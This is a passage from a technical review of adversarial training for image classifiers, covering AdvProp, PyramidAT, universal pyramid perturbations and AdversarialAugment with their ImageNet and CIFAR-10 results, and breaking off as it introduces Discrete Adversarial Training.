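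Suppose d is 10,000, so each weak feature has a mean of 0.1y. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly about 54% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is almost never wrong. An ordinary classifier that relies on this average scores nearly 100%. An attacker who can change every value by 0.2 moves the average from 0.1 to −0.1, and the classifier is then wrong almost every time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.8.

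*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (2020) restates Tsipras and colleagues' lemma that adversarial training gives the weak features a weight of zero. In the example, clean accuracy then drops from nearly 100% to 90%, while adversarial accuracy rises from about zero to 90%.

The tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness depends heavily on the radius. If the attacker can change each value by only 0.05, the average of the weak features is still 0.05, five standard deviations above zero. The weak features remain reliable under attack, so the model doesn't have to give up clean accuracy for robustness. This may partly explain why small radii reduce clean accuracy so little in practice.

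It is less clear how well the example applies to photographs. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes adversarial training as a filter that removes non-robust features, which are patterns that help on ordinary images but that small changes to an image can reverse. A network without them may lose clean accuracy, or it may just need more data. The review also notes that the literature has never defined these features precisely.

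*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) lists several of the competing explanations for why adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Some researchers blame a shortage of training data, and Raghunathan and others point to networks that have more weights than the data can determine. If the shortage of data is the cause, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the dataset grows. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that adding synthetic images to a vision transformer's training data raised both its clean and adversarial accuracy.

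Xie and colleagues, who developed AdvProp, think that adversarial examples and clean images come from different distributions, and that a network trained on one does not transfer well to the other. They tested this on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from B0 (the smallest) to B7. Trained only on adversarial examples with a radius of 4/255, B3 reached 78.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training. When they finished the training on clean images, B3 came within 0.2 points of its accuracy after ordinary training, and B7 exceeded its own by 0.3 points. So the larger network had learned something useful about ordinary photographs from the adversarial examples, although the final training on clean images might also have overwritten some of it.

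### A loss with two terms

Training on both kinds of image at once avoids this overwriting. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. Xie and colleagues use λ = 1, which is the equal weighting that Goodfellow and colleagues had used in 2014.

Mądry and colleagues' objective contains only the adversarial term, so doing well on a clean image doesn't lower the loss unless the network also withstands the worst perturbation of that image. If the objective also includes a term for clean images, a feature that helps on those images lowers the loss even if an attacker can reverse it. The adversarial examples then act as a kind of data augmentation that discourages the network from depending too heavily on such features.

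The conflict in the example remains. If a weighted sum of the features relies on the weak ones enough to correct the strong feature's mistakes, the attack with radius 0.2 defeats it almost every time. The two-term loss only lets the network favour clean accuracy over robustness to that attack.

Mixing clean and adversarial images in training isn't enough by itself, at least for ResNets. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for the much deeper ResNet-200. It can also lower adversarial accuracy. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 against perturbations with a radius of 16/255 and attacked it with 2,000 PGD steps. The network classified 39.2% of the attacked images correctly after training on adversarial examples alone, but only 20.9% after training on an equal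 mixture.

### Separate normalisation in AdvProp

Both groups of researchers blamed batch normalisation, a component of most convolutional networks. For each of the network's internal signals, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. It then scales and shifts the result by two learned numbers. At test time, the layer instead uses averages of the means and variances recorded during training.

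This works badly if the batch contains two different populations. Suppose a signal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 on adversarial examples. An equal mixture has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.87. Normalising with these figures gives the clean images a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.53, instead of 0 and 1. The numbers are invented, but Xie and Yuille found that adversarial examples produce larger means and variances than clean images.

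AdvProp, short for adversarial propagation, uses a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for adversarial examples. Both kinds of image share all the other layers.

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack the network with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers, to get an adversarial copy of each image.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main layers and compute its loss.
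4. Pass the adversarial batch through the network with the auxiliary layers and compute its loss.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

At test time, AdvProp discards the auxiliary set and normalises every image with the main one. It needs one set for all images because the network can't detect which are adversarial, and it uses the main set because the aim is accuracy on unattacked images. On clean ImageNet photographs, using the auxiliary set instead lowers B0's accuracy from 77.1% to 73.7% and B7's from 85.2% to 83.3%. Xie and colleagues take the smaller gap in B7 as a sign that large networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly.

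In Xie and Yuille's experiments, the same network performed very differently depending on which of the two sets it used. With the clean set, their ResNet-152 was 0.4 points more accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. Its accuracy under attack, using the adversarial set, was within a point of that of a purely adversarially trained network. The network is almost two classifiers, and a user must choose between them. AdvProp therefore doesn't refute Tsipras and colleagues, whose trade-off concerns a single classifier that has to do well both with and without an attack.

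It is not certain which part of the normalisation layer matters. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work suggested the separate rescaling numbers matter more than the separate means and variances.

### What AdvProp gains

AdvProp raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% for B7 and from 84.8% to 85.5% for B8, a larger network that Xie and colleagues built for the purpose. The 85.5% was a record for ImageNet without extra data. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points. Xie and colleagues picked the best of four attack strengths for each network using the same images on which they report accuracy, so gains this small might partly be luck.

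The improvements on shifted images are much larger. These are the results for four of the networks, with mCE for ImageNet-C (lower is better) and percentage accuracy for the other two.

| Network | Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | Ordinary | 70.7 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| B0 | AdvProp | 66.2 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| B3 | Ordinary | 62.9 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| B3 | AdvProp | 57.8 | 18.0 | 21.4 |
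| B5 | Ordinary | 62.3 | 29.4 | 20.8 |
| B5 | AdvProp | 56.2 | 34.4 | 24.4 |
| B7 | Ordinary | 59.4 | 37.7 | 21.8 |
| B7 | AdvProp | 52.9 | 44.7 | 26.6 |

All four networks improve on ImageNet-C, but only the larger two improve much on ImageNet-A.

Separate normalisation accounts for more of this gain in some networks than in others. Without it, mixed training gives B7 a clean accuracy of 85.1% and an mCE of 56.0, which is almost the whole clean gain and about half of the gain on ImageNet-C. The ResNets do worse under mixed training without separate normalisation, but AdvProp, which includes it, improves ResNet-50 by 0.4 points and ResNet-200 by 0.8. Xie and colleagues note that earlier attempts at mixed training used a perturbation radius of 16/255, whereas theirs is 4/255. The smaller radius keeps the populations of clean and adversarial images closer together.

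The exact shape of the perturbation set hardly seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues dropped the projection step, which keeps the search inside the l∞ ball, B7's clean accuracy was 85.3% instead of 85.2%. But the search took only five steps of one brightness level each, so it couldn't have gone far outside the ball.

AdvProp's main drawback is the computation it requires. Each image needs one pass for the clean loss, one for each attack step and one for the adversarial loss, so with the usual five attack steps, training takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Mei and colleagues confirmed the benefits on ResNet-50, where AdvProp raised clean accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 36.3% to 42.3%. But when they cut training to 15 epochs, so that it took no more computation than ordinary training, clean accuracy was only 66.8% and accuracy on ImageNet-R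 31.7%.

Fast AdvProp is a version of AdvProp that turns only a fifth of the images into adversarial examples, uses a single attack step, and reuses the gradients from the attack to update the weights. It takes as much computation as ordinary training and reaches 76.5% accuracy on clean images and 38.2% on ImageNet-R. Its gain on each is about a third of AdvProp's.

### Perturbing an image at several scales

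Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp doesn't directly apply to them. Herrmann and colleagues kept the two-term loss but changed the perturbation set.

They started from a weakness of pixel attacks. Raising the radius eventually lowers clean accuracy, because an attack that can change every pixel freely and by a large amount can destroy the object in the picture. Brightening a photograph also changes every pixel by a large amount, but the object stays recognisable because all the pixels move together. PyramidAT combines large changes that many pixels share with small changes to individual pixels. The altered image is

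$$x_a=C_{B_1}\Big(\tilde{x}+\sum_{s\in S}m_s\,C_{B_{\epsilon_s}}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

Here x̃ is the training image after ordinary augmentation, and S is now the list of scales. For each scale s, the perturbation δ_s has one value per colour channel, shared by all pixels in each s-by-s tile of the image. The inner clipping function limits every value in δ_s to between −ε_s and ε_s, and the multiplier m_s then enlarges the clipped values. The outer clipping function keeps the final pixel values within the valid range.

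Herrmann and colleagues use scales of 32, 16 and 1, multipliers of 20, 10 and 1, and a limit of 6/255 at every scale. For an image 224 pixels wide, the 32-pixel tiles form a 7 by 7 grid, which gives 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 values over the three colour channels. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Tile width in pixels | Free values | Multiplier | Largest shift in brightness levels |
|---|---|---|---|
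| 32 | 147 | 20 | 120 |
| 16 | 588 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 150,528 | 1 | 6 |

If all three scales push a pixel the same way, it can move by 186 of the 255 levels, or 73%. The pixel attack that Herrmann and colleagues use for comparison can move it by only 4 levels. But just 735 of the pyramid's values control 180 of those 186 levels, so these large shifts can't form fine patterns. Two pixels in the same 16-pixel tile receive the same coarse shift, and the finest scale can change the difference between them by at most 12 levels. If a cat's whisker is 40 levels lighter than the fur beside it in the same tile, at least 28 levels of contrast remain, unless the pixels reach pure black or white.

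This perturbation set contains changes that a small l∞ ball excludes, such as brightening the whole picture by 100 levels. It also emphasizes broad, low-frequency changes like fog, which norm-bounded training handled poorly. Herrmann and colleagues found that pyramid perturbations have most of their strength in low frequencies, and that a network trained on them is more robust to low-frequency noise than one trained on pixel perturbations.

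PyramidAT does best with perturbations of large l2 norm, but increasing the l2 norm of the pixel attack eventually lowers accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-C.

### Label leaking and the random target

The two-term objective uses a perturbation that raises the loss on the correct label. When Herrmann and colleagues trained a vision transformer on such perturbations, it became more accurate on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. Researchers call this label leaking. An attack on a panda photograph pushes the image away from "panda", so the perturbation carries information about the correct label. A network that learns to recognise these perturbations can predict the label from them without using the panda's features. The adversarial loss then becomes very small, and the network learns little that helps with other images. Mądry and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern in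 one-step training on CIFAR-10.

PyramidAT avoids the problem by picking a random label for each image, say "teapot", and searching for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in that label. The network still trains with the correct label, say "panda", but the perturbation carries information about teapots, which doesn't help the network guess that the picture shows a panda.

The search therefore no longer solves the inner maximisation in the objective. The easiest change that makes a panda look like a teapot may not be the one that most harms its classification as a panda. Danskin's theorem and the distributional guarantees assume the true worst case, so they apply even less well to PyramidAT than to norm-bounded training.

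Mei and colleagues couldn't use this remedy, because reusing gradients requires an attack on the correct label. Their low-compute attack leaked labels through batch normalisation, which lets information pass between images in the same batch. They stopped the leak by shuffling images between the groups that share normalisation statistics.

### Matched Dropout

Vision transformers normally train with Dropout, which sets a random selection of internal signals to zero at each step, and with stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers. Herrmann and colleagues use a probability of 0.1 for each. Both techniques keep the network from depending too much on any one component, and both are turned off at test time.

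Researchers usually switch off Dropout for the adversarial examples. In a two-term loss, the clean images then train a different random part of the network at each step, while the adversarial examples always train the complete network, which also classifies the test images. Herrmann and colleagues argue that this gives the adversarial term too much influence over the final model and so lowers clean accuracy. Matched Dropout uses the same random selection of signals and layers for the perturbation search, the clean loss and the adversarial loss.

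They tested the method on ViT-B/16, a base-sized vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The scores are percentage accuracies, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mean corruption error (mCE). The last column shows PyramidAT without Dropout in the adversarial term.

| Test set | Ordinary | Pixel | PyramidAT | PyramidAT, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.92 | 80.42 | 81.71 | 79.43 |
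| ImageNet-V2 | 67.49 | 68.78 | 70.82 | 67.40 |
| ObjectNet | 29.30 | 30.11 | 32.92 | 29.67 |
| ImageNet-A | 17.48 | 19.15 | 22.99 | 14.13 |
| ImageNet-C | 52.46 | 47.68 | 44.99 | 54.70 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.24 | 45.39 | 47.66 | 52.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 29.08 | 34.40 | 36.77 | 40.25 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 11.02 | 18.28 | 19.14 | 22.34 |

Without matched Dropout, PyramidAT is worse than ordinary training on clean images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, yet it is the best of the four on paintings, sketches and stylised pictures. So a model can become more robust to one kind of shift while becoming less robust to another. The unmatched network may depend more on outlines and less on texture, which would help it recognise a sketch of a panda but make a blurred photograph of one harder to recognise. Pixel training shows the same pattern, since removing Dropout from its adversarial term worsens its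 mCE from 47.68 to 51.45 but improves its ImageNet-R accuracy from 45.39% to 47.83%.

### What the pyramid adds

With matched Dropout, PyramidAT beats both ordinary training and pixel-level adversarial training on all eight test sets. Random perturbations of the same form produce only a small part of these gains.

The pyramid's contribution varies between test sets. Pixel training alone produces about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet-C and about nine tenths on Stylized-ImageNet, but less than a third on clean images, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The fine changes therefore seem to help mainly when texture is damaged or missing, and the coarse ones mainly on ordinary photographs and unusual views.

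Results from attacks at a single scale support the same conclusion. An attack with only the 16-pixel tiles gives a clean accuracy of 81.20%, better than the pixel attack's 80.42%, but a worse mCE, at 50.30. Combining the two attacks gives a clean accuracy of 81.65% and an mCE of 45.27. Adding the 32-pixel tiles improves these results very little, and adding a fourth scale improves neither measure.

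Herrmann and colleagues found that training the ordinary ViT-B/16 for longer didn't improve it, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gains. The gains also remained after fine-tuning on clean images at 384 by 384 pixels. The model trained with PyramidAT then had a clean accuracy of 83.26% and an mCE of 47.76, compared with 81.44% and 58.19 for the model trained without it.

Training with the pixel attack can lower accuracy on clean images in much smaller networks. The clean accuracy of ViT-Ti/16, a tiny transformer, fell from 64.27% to 62.78% with pixel training but rose to 65.61% with PyramidAT. With weaker random augmentation, pixel training also raised its accuracy, from 63.58% to 64.66%. A small network can apparently handle only a limited amount of difficulty in its training data, whether from augmentation or from attacks.

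### The records

Herrmann and colleagues also reported what were then the best results without extra training data on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 41.42), ImageNet-R (53.92%) and ImageNet-Sketch (41.04%). These figures are better than those in the table because the team chose the image processing, fine-tuning and Dropout setting separately for each benchmark.

All three new records depend on the choice of settings. The previous best results listed are an mCE of 42.50 on ImageNet-C and accuracies of 48.82% on ImageNet-R and 39.10% on ImageNet-Sketch. The PyramidAT network in the table, which uses the same settings for everything, beats none of them. The new records on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are close to the scores of the network with unmatched Dropout (52.34% and 40.25%), but that network's mCE of 54.70 is worse than that of ordinary training, so one network probably could not have held all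 three records. The comparison with ordinary training, in which mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 52.46 to 44.99, is much better evidence for the method because everything else stayed the same.

### More data and other architectures

The benefit persists with more data. Herrmann and colleagues pre-trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, and then fine-tuned it on clean ImageNet photographs. Using PyramidAT during pre-training raised final clean accuracy from 84.42% to 85.35%, lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 46.69 to 40.85, and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 55.77% to 62.44%. Pixel training gave about 40% of the clean gain and 58% of the ImageNet-C gain. Adversarial pre-training helped far more here than in Yi and colleagues' experiments, where it raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by one point, though the data, networks and perturbations all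 differed.

Results vary more on other architectures. MLP-Mixer divides images into patches like a vision transformer but uses simpler layers to combine them. Discrete ViT is a transformer that also converts each patch into an entry from a learned list.

| Network | Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.70 | 74.90 | 36.24 |
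| ResNet-50 | Pixel | 77.37 | 66.88 | 41.75 |
| ResNet-50 | PyramidAT | 77.48 | 66.77 | 43.32 |
| MLP-Mixer | Ordinary | 78.27 | 58.50 | 38.51 |
| MLP-Mixer | Pixel | 77.17 | 57.68 | 44.43 |
| MLP-Mixer | PyramidAT | 79.29 | 52.88 | 45.34 |
| Discrete ViT | Ordinary | 79.88 | 49.43 | 41.70 |
| Discrete ViT | Pixel | 80.08 | 48.93 | 48.00 |
| Discrete ViT | PyramidAT | 80.43 | 47.30 | 46.72 |

PyramidAT improves on ordinary training throughout, but its advantage over pixel-level adversarial training is large only for MLP-Mixer. For ResNet-50, which used AdvProp's separate normalisation layers, pyramid and pixel perturbations perform nearly equally except on ImageNet-R.

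ViT-B/16 may benefit more than ResNet-50 because the pyramid's tiles line up with its patches. Each patch lies inside a single tile at both coarse scales, so the coarse perturbation changes each patch's colour uniformly. ResNet-50 has no patches. But Discrete ViT does, and it benefits less than ViT-B/16, so alignment can't fully explain the difference. Moving the tiles by half a patch would be a simple test of whether alignment matters.

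### One pattern for the whole dataset

PyramidAT is as expensive as AdvProp, because it searches for a new perturbation for every image. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, search for a single pattern δ and add it to all the images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

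The maximum is now taken outside the average, so a single pattern is chosen for all images. This pattern can't raise the average loss more than patterns tailored to each image, so the network's problem is easier. In terms of distributionally robust optimisation, the search can only move the entire distribution in one direction, whereas PyramidAT can move each image differently. A shared pattern also can't leak labels, because it is the same for every class.

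The pattern δ changes gradually during training. The same backward pass computes the gradients for the weights and for δ, so the search itself requires no extra computation. The only added computation comes from passing each image through the network twice, once with the pattern and once without.

Chiang and colleagues trained ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer, on eight GPUs. The scores are again accuracies in per cent, except on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. Their ImageNet-C figures appear to use a different scale from Herrmann and colleagues', so we can't compare the two papers' figures on that benchmark.

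| Training | Hours | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.7 | 79.84 | 42.18 | 27.52 | 33.65 | 17.06 |
| Universal, radius 8/255 | 26.6 | 80.28 | 41.02 | 29.08 | 35.45 | 17.74 |
| Universal, radius 12/255 | 26.6 | 80.04 | 40.37 | 28.21 | 37.05 | 19.53 |
| PyramidAT, 1 step | 36.5 | 79.46 | 40.39 | 26.48 | 35.34 | 19.00 |
| PyramidAT, 3 steps | 61.8 | 80.19 | 38.91 | 30.09 | 37.75 | 20.96 |
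| PyramidAT, 5 steps | 88.9 | 80.10 | 38.84 | 30.04 | 38.63 | 21.21 |

PyramidAT works about as well with three steps as with five here. The universal pattern takes 57% less time than the three-step version and 70% less than the five-step version.

Chiang and colleagues' claim that their method retains most of PyramidAT's benefit is accurate for clean images but somewhat overstated for shifted ones. At a radius of 8/255, where clean accuracy is highest, their universal pattern retains only about a third of the gain from five-step PyramidAT on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and a sixth on Stylized-ImageNet. At 12/255, it retains more than half of the gain on these three tests, but the gain on clean images falls to 0.2 points and most of the gain on ImageNet-A disappears.

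Even the best gain in clean accuracy is small, at 0.44 points, and Chiang and colleagues chose the radius by looking at test accuracy. They checked the choice on ImageNet-V2 and found a similar gain of 0.43 points. The check is a little puzzling, because their ordinary network scores 79.81% on ImageNet-V2, almost the same as on ImageNet, whereas Recht and colleagues' networks scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet.

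Much of the benefit seems to overlap with the benefit of ordinary data augmentation. When Chiang and colleagues used only random crops and flips, the universal pattern raised clean accuracy from 72.90% to as much as 74.87%. With stronger augmentation, the gain shrank to less than half a point. Xie and colleagues' results for AdvProp showed a smaller overlap. Compared with basic preprocessing alone, AdvProp improved B7 by 0.9 points, a learned augmentation policy called AutoAugment improved it by 0.5, and the two together improved it by 1.2.

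The universal method needs both the pyramid and the clean term. Without the pyramid's coarse scales, clean accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary training at every radius tested. Without the clean term, it fell to 78.08%, 1.76 points below ordinary training.

Chiang and colleagues also measured how much each attack raised the network's error during training. The universal pattern raised it far less than the perturbations tailored to each image, despite its larger radius, yet it improved clean accuracy at least as much. They then checked whether training had reached a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, since this is a common explanation of good generalisation. PyramidAT left the network in a sharper region than ordinary training did, and the universal pattern made no noticeable difference to sharpness.

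## What is gained by searching through an image generator instead of pixels?

PyramidAT's tiles impose a crude rule about which pixels should change together, and they can't imitate blur or a damaged texture. A neural network trained to produce images has learned much more detailed rules. If the search can only change how such a network redraws a photograph, the changes to the image can be large and still leave the object recognisable.

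A trivial generator could multiply every pixel value by a single weight, normally 1. Reducing the weight to 0.5 darkens a white pixel by about 127 brightness levels but preserves every outline.

### How AdversarialAugment searches

Calian and colleagues call their method AdversarialAugment, or AdA. It relies on image-to-image networks, which take in a picture and return a version of it. With its trained weights φ, such a network c returns roughly the picture it received. Small changes δ to the weights distort the output, and AdA searches for the changes that most raise the classifier's loss:

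$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu}L\big(\theta,\,c_{\phi+\delta}(x),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \|\delta\|_{2,\phi}=\max_i\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}$$

Here φᵢ is the list of weights in the generator's layer i, and δᵢ is the change to them. The radius ν is relative, so every layer can change by up to the same fraction of its own size. On CIFAR-10 ν is 0.015, so a layer whose weights have an l2 length of 20 can change by up to 0.3. The effects of these small changes add up as the image passes through the layers.

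AdA works with any image-to-image network. Calian and colleagues tried four.

| Generator | Original task | Number of weights | Source of the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | Increasing an image's resolution | 1,369,859 | Released earlier, used by DeepAugment |
| CAE | Compressing images | 2,241,859 | Released earlier, used by DeepAugment |
| VQ-VAE | Encoding images with a learned list of vectors | 762,053 | Trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet |
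| U-Net | Filling in deleted pixels | 58,627 | Trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet |

DeepAugment, an older augmentation method, randomly distorts EDSR and CAE according to a long list of hand-written rules. AdA replaces the rules with gradients and a single radius.

The structure of AdA's four generators limits its search, even though each generator has far more weights than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a change that softens one edge softens similar edges throughout the picture.

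For each training image, AdA takes these steps.

1. Add a random change within the radius to every layer of the generator.
2. Pass the image through the altered generator and then through the classifier, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the generator's weights.
3. Move each of these weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink the change in any layer that exceeds its limit.
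4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, ten times in all on CIFAR-10 and three times on ImageNet.
5. Produce the final image and compare it with the original. If the damage is too great, mix some of the original back in.
6. Update the classifier on the result, and return the generator to its trained weights.

The comparison in step 5 uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 when they are identical. AdA allows the similarity to fall by at most 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. If an image exceeds the limit, AdA measures the similarity for nine mixtures of the original and the distorted image, fits a curve to the results, and picks the most distorted mixture that is within the limit according to the curve.

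Unlike AdvProp and PyramidAT, AdA has no separate term for clean images. The classifier trains only on what the altered generator produces, so its clean accuracy depends heavily on how faithful the generator is.

### Do the generators cover the corruptions?

Calian and colleagues give conditions under which an idealised form of AdA would work on unseen corruptions. The main condition, corruption coverage, requires that the generator can produce any corruption that may occur later with some permitted weights, and that no permitted weights change an image's correct label.

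If both parts hold, a classifier that makes no errors on the worst permitted distortion of each image also makes none on the other permitted distortions, including future ones. With unlimited training data and an exact search, AdA finds such a classifier, provided that the network can represent one. The theory of distributional robustness had a similar structure, but it covered only small pixel changes, which excluded most real corruptions. AdA permits any distortion the generator can produce, which could include fog.

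The generator will rarely cover every future corruption, so the paper's appendix relaxes that assumption. If 2% of images are so ambiguous that a permitted distortion could change their label, and 5% of future corruptions are outside what the generator can produce, then in the limit of unlimited data the classifier's error rate is at most 2% + 5% = 7%. The bound's usefulness depends on these two percentages, which nobody knows for a real camera.

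To test coverage, Calian and colleagues took 640 images from CIFAR-10-C and adjusted the weights of EDSR and CAE to make each network's output on the clean image as similar as possible to the corrupted copy. The average similarity was 0.91 for EDSR and 0.84 for CAE. Brightness and snow were the two corruptions neither network reproduced well. CAE did better than EDSR on fog, frost and snow, but worse on most other corruptions.

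These similarities are fairly high, but they are weaker evidence for coverage than they appear, because the test discouraged large weight changes with only a small penalty and did not keep them within the radius that AdA uses in training. A generator may be able to produce fog with weights that the search can never reach.

Coverage also doesn't predict where AdA helps. Neither generator reproduces snow well, yet training with EDSR cuts the error on snowy images from 24.1% to 12.9%. CAE reproduces fog better than EDSR does, but training with CAE raises the error on foggy images from 17.0% to 40.9%, while training with EDSR lowers it to 11.8%. So the benefit must come largely from something other than training on images that resemble the test corruptions. A network trained to be robust to many kinds of distortion may also be robust to some that were absent from its training.

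### AdversarialAugment on its own

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-50 adapted to small images. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C in per cent and accuracy on clean images. The last two rows show norm-bounded networks that Calian and colleagues trained for comparison, one with an l2 radius of 0.5 and one with an l∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | Clean accuracy |
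|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.37 | 42.95 | 32.00 | 19.75 | 26.17 | 91.17 |
| AdA with EDSR | 15.47 | 26.83 | 14.94 | 10.80 | 12.14 | 93.37 |
| AdA with U-Net | 23.11 | 36.47 | 24.59 | 15.53 | 19.18 | 92.56 |
| AdA with VQ-VAE | 26.77 | 26.12 | 25.38 | 28.09 | 27.34 | 78.30 |
| AdA with CAE | 29.15 | 26.96 | 26.68 | 31.66 | 30.74 | 75.18 |
| AdA with all four | 18.49 | 20.86 | 19.37 | 16.98 | 17.35 | 88.49 |
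| l2 | 17.42 | 13.93 | 15.20 | 19.34 | 20.33 | 91.02 |
| l∞ | 23.64 | 20.56 | 20.29 | 25.90 | 27.04 | 86.08 |

With EDSR, AdA nearly halves the error on corrupted images and raises clean accuracy by 2 points. The generator's clearest advantage is on fog and low contrast, the two corruptions that small pixel perturbations consistently made worse. Compared with ordinary training, the norm-bounded l2 network is much better on noise, but its error rises from 17.0% to 33.9% in fog and from 28.6% to 44.8% at low contrast. AdA with EDSR has lower errors than ordinary training on both, at 11.8% and 14.9%.

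AdA's overall lead of 2 points over l2 training is less secure. A radius of 0.5 is a common choice for resisting attacks, but Kireev and colleagues found that reducing it to 0.1 lowered the average error on corrupted images by 4 points. A similar improvement here would put the l2 network ahead of AdA on average, though probably still behind on weather corruptions.

The ordinary network is also weak, with a clean accuracy of 91.17%, about 4 points lower than that of Kireev and colleagues' smaller network. Laidlaw and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, whose results appear in the same paper's appendix, has an error of 25.80% on CIFAR-10-C. Against that baseline, AdA's gain would be about 10 points instead of 14.

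CAE and VQ-VAE failed on CIFAR-10. Both blur the image by discarding fine detail, and Calian and colleagues suspect that even a very small radius then severely damages an image only 32 pixels wide. Consistent with this, the network trained with CAE misclassifies 24.8% of clean images and 29.15% of corrupted ones. Corruption barely affects it because it learned from images that lacked much of the information needed to classify them.

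On ImageNet the ranking changes. The scores below are mCE for ImageNet-C and percentage accuracies for the other two.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.40 | 74.88 | 18.04 |
| AdA with EDSR | 79.59 | 73.05 | 23.19 |
| AdA with U-Net | 83.51 | 70.59 | 21.72 |
| AdA with VQ-VAE | 78.26 | 60.33 | 23.38 |
| AdA with CAE | 86.44 | 56.67 | 18.55 |
| AdA with all four | 75.03 | 73.20 | 24.43 |

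When AdA uses all four generators, each one distorts a quarter of every batch. This works better on ImageNet-C than using any one generator alone, even though two of the four make results worse when used alone. The variety of distortions evidently matters, and the batches also contain enough sharp images for the classifier to keep most of its clean accuracy.

To save computation, Calian and colleagues shrank the training images to 128 by 128 pixels but tested at 224 by 224. Their mCE figures are therefore not comparable with those of networks trained at 224 pixels. For example, their ordinary ResNet-50 scores 82.40, whereas the standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

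The gain on ImageNet-C is also uneven. The average error on noise rises slightly, from 76.0% to 78.6%. The error on pixelated images falls from 72.4% to 37.8%, which accounts for about two fifths of the improvement in average error. A network trained on shrunken images may have unusual difficulty with pixelation, so much of this gain might disappear at full resolution.

AdA also makes the classifier more resistant to pixel attacks, although it never perturbs pixels directly. On CIFAR-10, AdA with EDSR raises accuracy under an l∞ attack of one brightness level from 17.4% to 72.4%. Norm-bounded training reaches 82% to 86%, and its lead grows with the size of the attack.

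### The cost of searching through weights

Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator as well as the classifier. The search also needs more memory, because every image has its own set of changed weights. EDSR's weights take up 5.48 megabytes, so storing separate changes for a CIFAR-10 batch of 1,024 images would take about 5.6 gigabytes. Calian and colleagues save memory by running the search on eight images at a time on each processor, or one at a time for ImageNet, but this makes training slower. Perceptual adversarial training needs even more computation, since it repeats the entire search up to five times to find the right penalty.

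Despite all this computation, AdA alone does not beat the best random augmentation. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix has an error of 12.26%, and AdA's lowest published error comes from combining it with AugMix and DeepAugment.

Generators also limit which changes the search can find. Image-to-image networks are good at local changes such as blur but poor at global ones such as rotation. Calian and colleagues suggest adding a layer that moves and rotates the image, with the search choosing the angle.

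### Discrete Adversarial Training

In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe that adversarial training often improves the ordinary accuracy of language models. They attribute this to text consisting of discrete symbols, so that an adversarial change to a sentence may be a typing error people make, whereas an adversarial change to pixels doesn't look like anything a camera produces. Their method, Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT), turns images into symbols before training on them.

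DAT uses VQGAN, a network with three parts. An encoder converts the image into a grid of vectors, with one vector for each 8 by 8 block of pixels in the main experiments. A codebook holds 16,384 learned vectors, and each vector in the grid gives way to the nearest one in the codebook. A decoder then draws an image from the codebook vectors. A photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a 28 by 28 grid, or 784 codes. If v is the encoder's vector at one position and z₁ to z_K are the codebook entries, the replacement is

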